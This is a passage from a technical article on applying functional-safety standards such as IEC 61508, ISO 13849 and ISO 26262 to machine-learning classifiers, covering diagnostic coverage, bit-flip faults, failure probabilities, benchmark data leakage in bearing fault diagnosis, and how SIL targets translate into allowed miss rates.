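Here λᵢ is the dangerous failure rate for fault type i and rᵢ is the classifier's recall for it. This is the same weighted average that ISO 13849 uses for a chain of devices such as the saw's switch and contactor. A test score is also a weighted average, but its weights come from the number of examples in the test set. The following figures for the valve are invented:

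| Fault | Recall | Share of test set | Share of dangerous failures in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck open | 99.9% | 90% | 50% |
| Valve closes too slowly | 99% | 9% | 25% |
| Closed valve leaks | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| **Weighted average** | | **99.3%** | **87.2%** |

A test set can easily become this lopsided. A laboratory can simulate a stuck valve hundreds of times in an afternoon by clamping it, but to record leaks it needs valves with worn seats.

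Under ISO 13849, the test score of 99.3 percent suggests high diagnostic coverage, but the actual coverage of 87.2 percent is low. If the valve fails dangerously once in a million hours, coverage of 99.3 percent would leave about 7 × 10⁻⁹ undetected dangerous failures per hour, and coverage of 87.2 percent would leave about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. In a single channel, only the first rate would satisfy SIL 3.

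Under this formula, perfect recognition of stuck valves would add only 0.05 percentage points of coverage, while raising the recall for leaks from 50 to 62 percent would lift coverage above 90 percent. To reach 99 percent, the classifier would have to recognise about 97 percent of leaks.

Developers often don't know the field rates well. They can then use the lowest recall among the listed faults, here 50 percent, as a cautious estimate of coverage for those faults, because the true coverage cannot be lower. Unlisted faults need separate treatment. A classifier trained on only three faults and a healthy state may well label an unfamiliar fault as healthy, so without evidence to the contrary a careful analyst would count the recall for such a fault as zero.

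Frequent testing makes it more likely that the classifier will diagnose a fault before the next demand, but it improves recall less than one might hope. A leaking valve sounds much the same at every test, so a frozen model that misses the leak today will probably miss it tomorrow.

Frequent testing also multiplies false alarms. Suppose the valve fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the classifier checks it every hour, and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent. In that time the classifier will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one true alarm. The plant will stop needlessly about nine times a year, and operators who find a healthy valve each time may start to ignore the alarm. With a check every minute, the plant would stop more than once a day. The developer can raise the alarm threshold, but this lowers recall, probably first for leaks, whose signal differs least from that of a healthy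 valve. For a rare fault, the false-alarm rate may therefore limit achievable coverage more than the model's ability to recognise the fault.

### When the chip that runs the model fails

For the chip, engineers calculate diagnostic coverage (DC) or the single-point fault metric (SPFM) in the usual way. Salay and colleagues give the example of an artificial neuron that randomly changes its connections in service, which is a conventional fault in the underlying platform even though it sounds like a machine-learning problem. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) likewise leaves faults in a model's execution to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

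Researchers study bit flips more than any other fault. A neural network has millions of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. A computer stores each weight as a row of zeros and ones, and radiation or electrical noise can turn a zero into a one or a one into a zero. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a weight that changes from 0101 to 1101, which in plain binary is a change from 5 to 13.

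Most computers store fractions in a floating-point format, where some bits hold the digits and others, called the exponent, hold the order of magnitude. In the common 32-bit version, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is so large that the other numbers in the calculation barely affect the result. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which single flips in the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's output nearly random.

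The effect also depends on the original value. The same flip in the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 2.0 into zero, which may barely change the network's output. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to reduce the number of trials needed in fault injection, where engineers deliberately flip bits and compare the network's outputs with those of an undisturbed run. Trying every bit, location and input is impossible for a large network. As a reference, the team flipped every bit of the intermediate results in one small network, on 5,000 images. For larger networks, the method groups values that a flip affects similarly and concentrates the trials on groups that are common and whose effect is hard to predict. It needed up to 72 times fewer trials than an established sampling method, with average reductions of about 45 times for intermediate results and 11 times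 for weights. The experiments flip one bit at a time in software, whereas a real disturbance can hit several bits at once, so the method reduces the number of trials without making the fault model more realistic.

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) examines how many bit flips change a network's answer. The researchers simulated the circuits of a chip designed for neural networks and flipped bits in its registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. They ran three small networks, two that read handwritten digits and one that sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into categories.

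| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Flips that changed the category, in the most vulnerable register |
|---|---|---|
| Simple three-layer network, digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet (an image network), digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

The accumulator, which adds up the products of inputs and weights, was the most sensitive part. It is 32 bits wide, so a bit flip can produce a very large error, and it holds its sum for many clock cycles, so a disturbance is more likely to corrupt it. Flips in most of the 8-bit registers rarely mattered, partly because the chip rounds and clips its results before passing them to the next layer.

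Jonckers and colleagues attribute the tenfold difference between the two digit readers to LeNet's greater redundancy. They think LeNet is more fragile on photographs because its outputs are less confident there, so a smaller error can change the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the task and the accuracy together, so it cannot separate their effects. TR 5469 describes the vulnerability of deep networks to such errors as low. That is consistent with these results when averaged over the whole chip, but the average is a poor guide for someone designing an accumulator.

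Unlike a bit flip in an accumulator, which disappears with the next calculation, a flip in a stored weight remains until somebody reloads the weights. *SPINE* (2026) measures how many of these weight flips a network can tolerate. The tool connects to a processor through a debugger and flips randomly chosen bits in one layer's weights, one after another, until the network gives a wrong prediction. It then restores the original weights and begins again. For each layer, it counts the flips that came before the wrong prediction. These flips resemble the latent faults of ISO 26262.

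Engineers have several well-understood defences against flipped bits. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data and checks for a mismatch whenever the processor reads it. With enough check bits, it can locate and correct the wrong bit. *SANAI* (2026), which also guards against attackers who flip bits on purpose, uses 14 check bits for every 112 bits of weights. It stores them in the weights' least significant bits, where they hardly affect the result. Any two valid patterns differ in at least five bits, so a single flip cannot turn one into another. In tests on 10,000 random blocks with one flip and 10,000 with two, the correcting version repaired every block. A cruder alternative is to store three copies and take a majority vote, which *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy* does only for the most critical weights.

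Freezing the model makes another check simple. Before release, the developer computes a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights. The device recomputes it at regular intervals, and any difference means the memory is corrupt. A good 32-bit checksum misses only about one in four billion cases of random corruption. If the model kept learning, its weights would change legitimately, and each update would make the stored checksum out of date. A frozen model also lets the device process a stored test image from time to time and compare the output with the known result, bit for bit.

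The weight checksum does not reveal an error in the accumulator, because the weights are still correct. For this, Jonckers and colleagues point to checksums on the arithmetic itself, after which the chip can repeat a faulty calculation. A layer multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ and adds the products to obtain each output yⱼ. Leaving aside constant terms, the sum of the outputs must satisfy

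**Σⱼ yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ × (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)**

The expression in brackets depends only on the weights, so for a frozen model the developer can calculate it once. The chip then needs only one extra sum per layer. If the two sides differ, the calculation contains an error.

With such measures, a chip can reach a high coverage while running a poor classifier. The LeNet that sorts photographs puts 29 percent of them into the wrong category even when the chip works perfectly. Suppose bits flip in the chip's accumulators at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Up to 30 percent of these flips, or 300 FIT, change the category. If the arithmetic check catches 99 percent of those, 3 FIT remain, which is within the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. With no other faults to consider, the SPFM would be 99.7 percent, above the target of 99 percent.

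Fault injection cannot reveal those errors, because it compares the faulty run's answer with the network's fault-free answer rather than the correct one. If both runs miss a crouching worker, the test records no effect. The chip's DC therefore shows how reliably the hardware executes the model, including the model's mistakes.

### Can a deterministic model have a failure probability?

Engineers disagree about whether a figure like the camera's 10⁻² dangerous failures per hour is a legitimate failure rate. A frozen model's errors are systematic, and systematic failures traditionally have no rate in functional safety.

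The question divided the aviation committee that is drafting ARP6983. Pai (2023) reported in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that opinions had split as they once had over conventional software. EASA's draft guidance accepted failure rates for trained models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has no failure rate.

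Existing practice favours the sceptics. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aircraft developers have so far allocated numerical safety targets only to hardware. The guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Like the car and machinery standards, they require rigour instead. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) say they believe the functional-safety standards also disallow or strongly discourage a design with an explicit probability of missing its safety requirements. Ladkin calls the statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial.

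Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, take the opposite view. They regard machine learning as elaborate curve fitting, and a statistician can estimate how often a fitted curve is wrong. They therefore propose to assign part of the allowed rate of dangerous random failures to the model's errors, and to assess the rest of the system as usual.

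Their example is a classifier that sorts objects by a single measured value. The values in each category follow a normal distribution, and the classifier compares each one with a threshold z. The probability of overlooking an object from the upper category is

**β = Φ((z − m) / σ)**

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that category and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a sensor reads 0 on average for an empty zone and 6 for an occupied one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A threshold of 3 misses about 0.13 percent of people. To reduce this to 10⁻⁸, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.4, and more than a third of the readings from an empty zone would then trigger an alarm.

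Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. This limitation is serious because at 10⁻⁸ the threshold lies 5.6 standard deviations from the mean, where a developer will hardly ever have data. If real readings fall that far from the mean slightly more often than the normal curve predicts, the result may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Pai's 2025 paper gives a definition that needs no particular distribution. A frozen model answers each possible input x either always correctly or always wrongly. Let e(x) be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and let P(x) be the probability that x occurs in use. Then

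**P(failure) = Σ e(x) × P(x)**

All the randomness is in the input distribution, P(x). Suppose that 95 percent of the people who enter a zone are standing, 4 percent are crouching in the open and 1 percent are crouching behind a pallet. The model always recognises people in the first two groups and never those behind pallets, so its failure probability is 1 percent. In a warehouse where 10 percent of people crouch behind pallets, the same frozen model has a failure probability of 10 percent.

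A deterministic program can have a failure probability if its inputs arrive at random, which answers the simplest objection, that determinism rules one out. Pai uses this definition to derive requirements for an aircraft warning system. Where developers cannot prove that a function is correct, TR 5469 also allows them to derive acceptable failure rates from the targets for the whole system, provided they justify the result.

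There is even a precedent in machinery. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest borrowing a rule from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. The probability P that the sensor's output is safe must satisfy

**P > 1 − L / D**

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3 the specification requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to four demands an hour. A laser scanner's errors also depend on its surroundings, and engineers nevertheless give it a probability. The analogy works best for a model that measures a distance, which is the example the two authors use, because its errors form a distribution that one can plot. An image classifier is further removed, since no single variable separates the scenes it handles well from those it does not.

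A better objection is that nobody knows P(x), the distribution of inputs. Burton also uses the measured error rate as a stand-in for the probability of failure on demand, but writes that developers can never fully characterise this distribution for a system as complex as an automated car. A simple test score treats every image in the test set as equally likely, and errors cluster under particular conditions. Burton concludes that a measured failure rate alone will typically not be enough, and that developers also need evidence about what causes the errors.

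Hardware failure rates depend on conditions too. A contactor welds sooner if it switches a heavier load. But a maker can state the load, voltage and number of switching cycles on a data sheet, and a buyer can check them. The conditions for a camera include everything that might appear in front of it. A classifier's failure probability therefore applies to only one operational profile (the frequencies with which inputs and conditions occur) and means very little if that profile isn't stated.

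The sceptics' case is strongest when engineers put such a probability into formulas meant for hardware. Two contactors in series that each fail independently on 1 percent of demands fail together on 0.01 percent, but two copies of a frozen classifier that receive the same image make the same mistakes, so they fail together on 1 percent. The usual approximation for the PFD, half the test interval times the undetected failure rate, doesn't hold either. It assumes that a part works when new and that testing and repair restore it to that condition. A classifier has its errors from the first day, and replacing the camera with an identical one removes none of them.

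An average failure rate can also hide differences in risk between people. In the pallet example, the model fails for 1 percent of visitors overall, but every time for a worker whose job is to crouch behind pallets. A random hardware fault would threaten everyone who enters the zone about equally. A developer who states an overall failure probability should therefore also state one for each hazardous situation. This requires test data that follow the hazard analysis, as TR 5469 specifies.

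On balance, the case for assigning a probability is stronger, provided that the probability comes with an operational profile and the usual requirements for careful development still apply. Braband and Schäbe accept the second condition, since they want an assessor to examine the model in addition to the normal procedure. Refusing to state a number would leave the misses out of the total without making them rarer. For the camera, that total is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour from a well-monitored chip plus 10⁻² from the classifier, so raising the chip's DC from 99 to 99.9 percent would make practically no difference.

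## How accurate are classifiers in safety-related tasks?

A classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on where its test data come from. One recent model for diagnosing machine faults was 99.4 percent accurate on data from the machines in its training set, but only 20 to 63 percent accurate on a machine outside it. In a deliberately hard test of person detection around a robot, the software missed a quarter of the people in view. Scores near 99 percent are common in published work, but many come from tests much easier than the work the classifiers would do in practice.

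### People in factories and on roads

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues tested person detection for a robot arm that has to stop when a worker comes near (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*). Three ceiling cameras filmed people beside the arm in a laboratory that imitates a production hall. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people the researchers had marked in 2,520 frames, or about 25 percent.

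The team looked for scenes in which detectors tend to fail, so this figure does not predict the miss rate on an ordinary shift. The failures are still concerning because the scenes are quite ordinary. Some people were partly hidden, for instance by a box they were carrying. Others were in unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe, whereas most training image collections show people walking or standing upright. Unusual clothing, such as a fire protection suit, can also cause a detector to miss a person.

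The miss rate counts missed people frame by frame, so it does not show whether the detector misses each worker in some frames or a quarter of the workers in every frame. A developer also needs to know how many people the detector missed the whole time they were in the danger zone.

For road traffic, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors, five designed for pedestrians and three versions of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12. The images came from EuroCity Persons, a collection taken by day and night in 31 cities in 12 European countries, with added information on each pedestrian's pose. The study measured each detector's equal opportunity difference, which is the gap in recall between two groups, such as people in different leg positions.

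Hidden joints in the lower body reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. This is a problem because parked cars on the street and pallets or workbenches in a factory hide a person's legs before the head. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and also the smallest gaps between groups, so in this comparison developers did not have to choose between a good average and even performance.

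A safety requirement can limit how much a classifier's accuracy varies between conditions. In an example from *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a module that checks whether a car is inside its permitted area must reach 99 percent accuracy. Its accuracy must also not differ by more than 2 percent between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads. No one has yet shown that the module meets these requirements.

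### Faults in familiar and unfamiliar machines

Fault-diagnosis classifiers have some of the highest published scores. Most of the research concerns rolling bearings, in which a cage spaces balls or rollers between an inner and an outer ring. Damage to any of these parts changes the machine's vibration, and a classifier can learn to recognise the change. These classifiers are mostly used for maintenance, but the same technique could monitor a motor or valve in a safety function, where its recall would count towards diagnostic coverage (DC).

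Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained one model on ten public bearing datasets. Besides the vibration signal, the model receives images of its frequencies and a description of the bearing, speed and load. The researchers merged all the data, shuffled them and kept a tenth for testing. On these 3,508 samples the model named the correct state 99.4 percent of the time:

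| State of the bearing | Test samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,030 | 99.4% |
| Inner ring damaged | 625 | 99.5% |
| Outer ring damaged | 1,038 | 99.5% |
| Ball or roller damaged | 583 | 99.7% |
| Cage damaged | 232 | 97.8% |

The model classified cage faults least accurately, probably because the datasets contain so few of them. But it labeled four of the five missed cage faults as outer-ring faults, and a function that stops the machine for any fault would still have stopped it in those four cases. Diagnostic coverage depends on how many damaged bearings the model classified as healthy. The per-class figures imply 2 of 2,478, a miss rate below 0.1 percent.

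Zou and colleagues then made the test harder. For each of 26 combinations of speed and load, they trained the model without that combination and then tested the model on it. Next they left out each of the ten datasets in turn, so the model had to diagnose a machine it had no data on. Finally, they gave the model labelled samples from the new machine, at most five of each state under each of up to three operating conditions.

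| Origin of the test data | Correct state named | Faulty or healthy correctly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of all data | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Speed and load absent from training | 54–100% | 59–100% |
| Machine absent from training | 20–63% | 63–91% |
| The same new machines, after extra training on a few samples | 57–100% | 77–100% |

Guessing among the five possible states would be right about 20 percent of the time, so the model did no better than chance on the worst new machine. The scores in the last column are higher, but a detector that always reported a fault would score about 71 percent on the mixed test set, because that share of the samples came from damaged bearings. The model scored below 71 percent on five of the ten new machines, although the share of damaged bearings varies between datasets.

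Under new operating conditions, the lowest scores came at intermediate speeds. The lowest, 54 percent, was at the middle one of three speeds. In one dataset the model scored 57 percent at 40 revolutions per second, although the data include slower and faster speeds, and it did better at 65. The researchers attribute the low scores to speeds and loads at or beyond the edge of the training range, where a machine may start to resonate, but that explains only some of the results. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier will work at an intermediate speed just because it works at slower and faster ones.

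Extra training on the new machine helped a lot in some cases. It raised accuracy from 20 to 96 percent on one machine, but accuracy stayed below 70 percent on four others. A manufacturer could do this training when installing a machine and then freeze the model again, but it would need separate evidence for each machine's model.

### The same bearings in training and test data

The 99.4 percent figure has another weakness. The researchers shuffled the samples before dividing them, so data from the same bearing, and probably from the same continuous recording, ended up in both the training and the test data. Each bearing and test rig vibrates slightly differently. A model can therefore learn that a certain hum comes from bearing 12, which has a damaged inner ring, without learning to recognize inner-ring damage in other bearings. This is a case of data leakage, in which a model can score well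 on the test by using a connection that will not exist in real use.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, demonstrate the effect with simulated data. They invented 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features of each sample indicate a fault, with an average of 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A further 48 features merely identify the bearing. The best honest method is to average the three useful features and report a fault above 0.75. Its accuracy is

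**Φ(0.75 × √3) ≈ 90.3%**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No classifier can beat this on new bearings. When the researchers tested with further samples from the training bearings, their classifiers scored higher than 90.3 percent, which they could only have done by recognising individual bearings.

The test with familiar bearings also ranked the methods wrongly. Logistic regression, which can weigh all 51 features at once, did better on it than a small decision tree, which can use only a few. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training data included four or more bearings.

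Earlier studies found large drops in accuracy when they kept the test bearings out of training, but they also trained on fewer bearings, which could have caused part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training one neural network on real data and changing only the test set.

Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the fault types. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher fault score to a random sample with the fault than to a random sample without it, so guessing would score 50 percent. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network.

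| Dataset | New bearings only | Including training bearings at another load, speed or damage level | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve University | 63–64% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 54–77% | 87–92% | 98.6–100% |
| University of Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | 99.9–100% |

In the Case Western experiment, networks trained on a single bearing for each type of fault recognised those bearings perfectly under other loads. On new bearings, one network scored 95 percent for inner-ring faults but only 54 percent for outer-ring faults, close to guessing. The very low scores on new bearings are partly due to the tiny training set, so they do not show the best result possible with the data.

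The middle column matters for reading other studies because many researchers divide their data by load or speed. If the same bearings are in both parts, the model can still recognise them, so the test is less strict than it seems. This probably also applies to the 26 tests with new operating conditions by Zou and colleagues, so the 54 to 100 percent may overstate how well their model performs. Their tests on entirely new machines avoid this problem but add another difficulty, because the new machine also has different sensors, dimensions and background noise.

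The practice is widespread. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided the data at random, nine divided it by operating condition, and one did not explain its method. The reported results ranged from above 94 percent to 100 percent, and most were above 98 percent. Earlier reviews found the same problem in 40 of 41 studies that used the Case Western data and in 49 of 55 bearing papers published between 2020 and 2024.

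Whether a test counts as leaky depends on the intended use. Maintenance crews replace bearings, so a monitor has to work on bearings that did not exist when the model was trained, and it should be tested on bearings that are not in the training data. For the person detector, the equivalent precaution would be to put all pictures of one worker, and ideally of one factory, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

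### Scores after the correction

Vieira and colleagues also tried to get the best performance they could without leakage. They compared several models, adjusted their settings, and averaged the results over 100 different divisions of the bearings. From the best model for each dataset they calculated how many false alarms a developer would have to accept in order to detect 90 percent of each fault:

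| Dataset | Average AUROC | Inner ring | Outer ring | Ball | Cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 93.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 46.3% |
| Case Western | 85.1% | 27.0% | 41.7% | 34.8% | not tested |
| Paderborn | 79.6% | 24.0% | 60.2% | not tested | not tested |

These percentages are the share of samples without a given fault that would still trigger an alarm for it. The average AUROC is 93.1 percent, but that average includes a cage detector that would raise a false alarm for almost half of these samples. Even the best detector in the table, with 6.5 percent false alarms, would interrupt a machine more than once a day on average if it made an independent check every hour. These classifiers would therefore be hard to use even at the bottom of the 90 to 99 percent range.

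The results depended strongly on which bearings were in the test. For Paderborn, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across the 100 divisions. A researcher who tried only one division could honestly have reported an excellent result or a very poor one.

The low scores in the table are probably due mainly to the shortage of damaged bearings in the standard datasets, rather than to the limits of machine learning. The Ottawa dataset has five bearings for each type of fault, and the part of the Paderborn data used here has 17 bearings in all. When the researchers trained on more bearings but kept the total amount of training the same, the scores rose. More recordings from the same few bearings would help much less, because the model would mainly learn more about those particular bearings.

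The original Paderborn study reported 98.3 percent accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing, and at least two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions but could not reproduce these results. They used a somewhat different selection of bearings and a different measure, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap, so the 98.3 percent figure is not settled.

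### Why so many results are near 99 percent

The popularity of a few small datasets explains much of the clustering. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) noted that most deep-learning methods, even simple ones, exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the Case Western data. It explained that laboratory staff had made the defects artificially, and that a clean artificial pit is much easier to detect than the flaking and roughness of an old bearing. It also warned that researchers could not compare their results because each had selected the training and test data at random.

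Later work found a more basic problem with the Case Western dataset. It contains only one healthy configuration, with one good bearing at each end of the motor. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any split of the healthy recordings between training and testing causes leakage. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by excluding those recordings. They took their healthy examples from the undamaged bearing at the opposite end of the motor from each fault, and trained on one end and tested on the other.

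The Paderborn dataset includes bearings that staff damaged on purpose and bearings that wore out in accelerated life tests. Models trained on the first kind did poorly on the second. A developer who can only get training data by damaging parts on purpose should expect the same problem, for example with the shut-off valve from the previous section.

Image classifiers are also more accurate on clean data with few categories. The LeNet network from the bit-flip experiments was much more accurate on handwritten digits than on photographs of animals and vehicles. The digits are on a plain background and vary far less than the photographs.

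A benchmark also usually fixes the list of possible answers. Each bearing in the ten merged datasets is healthy or has one of four faults, and the model only has to choose among these five conditions. Real bearings can have two faults at once, or one that is not on the list. Vieira and colleagues' model gives a separate yes or no for each fault, which allows for combinations, but they excluded the Paderborn bearings with combined damage because there were only three. A test without unlisted faults also can't measure how often a model would classify a bearing with such a fault as healthy.

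### Comparing scores from different studies

One study's 99 percent accuracy can't be ranked against another's 93 percent AUROC because accuracy and AUROC are different quantities. Even results with the same metric name may not be comparable.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how many of the test images show a person. For the invented camera from the first section, 180 of 260 alarms were correct, a precision of 69 percent. Suppose a second team tests the same camera on 10,000 images, half of which show a person. It would recognise 4,500 people and raise about 41 false alarms, so its precision would be 99 percent, even though the classifier and its miss rate are the same in both tests.

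Recall depends on the alarm threshold and on who counts as a person, but not on the share of images that contain people. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of traffic datasets, reports that some pedestrian benchmarks include riders and people standing still. The Caltech dataset also includes someone sitting down and someone walking through an enclosed corridor above the street. Ignoring the person in the corridor lowers a detector's measured recall, although no car could hit that person.

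Object detectors draw a box around each person they find, and the usual scoring rules accept a detection only if this box overlaps sufficiently with the one an annotator drew. If the box is much too large, the detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a robot would have stopped correctly. Many studies combine the results for different thresholds and categories into a single figure called mean average precision (mAP). Kurzidem and colleagues consider mAP unsuitable for safety because a model can score highly and still make systematic errors. They recommend using the absolute numbers of misses and false alarms instead.

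Averages can mislead even within one dataset. Zou and colleagues compared their model with eight older methods on the Paderborn data:

| Operating condition | Eight older methods | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 revolutions per second, higher torque | 26–39% | 65% |
| 25 revolutions per second, higher torque | 66–77% | 89% |
| 25 revolutions per second, lower torque | 70–99% | 94% |
| **Published average** | **57–72%** | **83%** |

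The new model's average accuracy is 10.6 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method. In the easiest condition, however, seven of the eight older methods beat it, so an operator whose machine always runs that way would do better with one of those. The method that averaged 72 percent was wrong more often than right at the slow speed. The older methods' published averages count the middle condition twice because their source divided it into two, while the new model's average does not. Weighting the conditions equally would increase the new model's lead to 11.6 points.

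### When the reference answers are wrong

All these scores also depend on the labels being correct, since developers use them as the reference answers for judging the classifier. Labels from a bearing laboratory are fairly safe, because somebody damaged the bearing or took it apart afterwards. For images, people usually supply the labels, and they overlook or misjudge things. Kurzidem and colleagues list label quality among the problems developers face when collecting data.

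Suppose a classifier chooses between two categories, such as "person" and "empty". Let m be the share of answers that disagree with the labels and ε the share of labels that are wrong. The true error rate then lies anywhere between two limits:

**|m − ε| ≤ true error rate ≤ m + ε**

If a classifier scores 99 percent and 1 percent of the labels are wrong, both m and ε are 1 percent, and the true error rate is between 0 and 2 percent. It is 0 if every disagreement is the annotator's mistake, and 2 percent if the classifier repeats all of the annotator's mistakes and makes as many of its own. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which case applies, however many images the test includes.

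A higher test score may mean that the classifier is repeating errors in the labels. If 1 percent of the test labels are wrong and the classifier agrees with 99.8 percent of all the labels, it must have repeated at least four fifths of the wrong ones, so its true error rate is at least 0.8 percent. This can easily happen when the same annotators label the training and test images, because the model learns their recurring mistakes.

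Even a tiny label-error rate can matter for a safety function. If 20 of the 9,800 "empty" images in the invented camera's test set actually show a worker half hidden behind a pallet, and both the annotator and the classifier missed them, only 0.2 percent of the labels are wrong. Correcting them lowers the camera's accuracy from 99 to 98.8 percent, but its recall falls from 90 to 82 percent, because it recognised 180 of 220 people rather than 180 of 200.

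Rechecking the 100 images where the classifier and annotator disagree would not find any of these 20 workers, because they are all in the 9,900 images where the two agree. To find them, the developer has to have people relabel at least a sample of those 9,900 images too, preferably with help from something that does not share the camera's weakness, such as a second camera at another angle or a record of who was in the room.

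## What accuracy does a safety target demand of a classifier?

A recall between 90 and 99 percent can be enough for SIL 1 if people enter the danger zone no more than once a year. If someone enters every hour, SIL 1 requires more than 99.999 percent. These figures apply to each entry as a whole. A camera usually takes many pictures during one entry, so the recall needed per picture may be much lower.

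*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, states that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy and that this is too low to meet the hazard rates the SILs allow. The conclusion is right for most railway functions, but the comparison leaves out the demand rate.

### From a miss rate to a PFD or PFH

Let m be the share of demands that the classifier misses and D the number of demands per hour. In low demand mode, with at most one demand a year, m is the classifier's contribution to the PFD. With more frequent demands, its contribution to the PFH is

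**PFH = D × m**

A limit of L dangerous failures per hour therefore allows a miss rate of at most L / D. The table gives the upper limits on m for each SIL.

| Level | One demand a year or fewer | One a day | One an hour | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
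| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A recall of 90 to 99 percent corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻², which is the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 1. But if there is one demand a day, SIL 1 requires a recall above 99.976 percent.

Despite the jump between the first two columns, their measures nearly agree at one demand a year. Over a year's 8,760 hours, the hourly limit for SIL 1 adds up to 0.088, close to the PFD limit of 0.1. A classifier with 99 percent recall meets the hourly limit for SIL 1 at up to about nine demands a year.

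All these limits apply to the complete safety function, so the classifier and the hardware must meet them together. Morikawa and Matsubara take their rule from a sensor specification with six performance classes. Even the least demanding class requires a safe output with a probability above 99.76 percent.

Reducing the demand rate is often easier than improving the model. Suppose a locked gate cuts the number of people entering a danger zone from one an hour to one a month. The miss rate that SIL 1 allows then rises from 0.001 to 0.73 percent, a rate some existing classifiers might achieve.

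### From accident statistics to a single encounter

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how to derive such limits for a car. BMW used the method for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The paper's examples use simplified numbers but show every step from the accident statistics to the allowed failure probability.

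The starting point is that the automated car should injure fewer people per hour than human drivers do. In the example, human driving leads to ten deaths in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers then list the situations in which the car could do harm and give each a share of the total. For a brief event, such as a car cutting in, they calculate

**injury rate = λ × p(failure) × p(collision) × p(injury)**

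where λ is how often the event occurs per hour, and each probability assumes that the previous step has happened.

In one example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. This happens once in 50 hours of driving. If the automated car fails to react, it always hits the stopped vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. The engineers allow this situation 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate, so the failure probability may be at most

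**10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷**

or one failure in two million encounters. A car that reacted in 99 percent of encounters would cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, 2,000 times the human rate.

The same calculation can show that a car needs no recall for a sufficiently rare hazard. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls into the gap between the automated car and the car ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacted and one collision in ten caused severe injuries, such collisions would occur about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. The team accepts this risk and sets no requirement for detecting falling trees.

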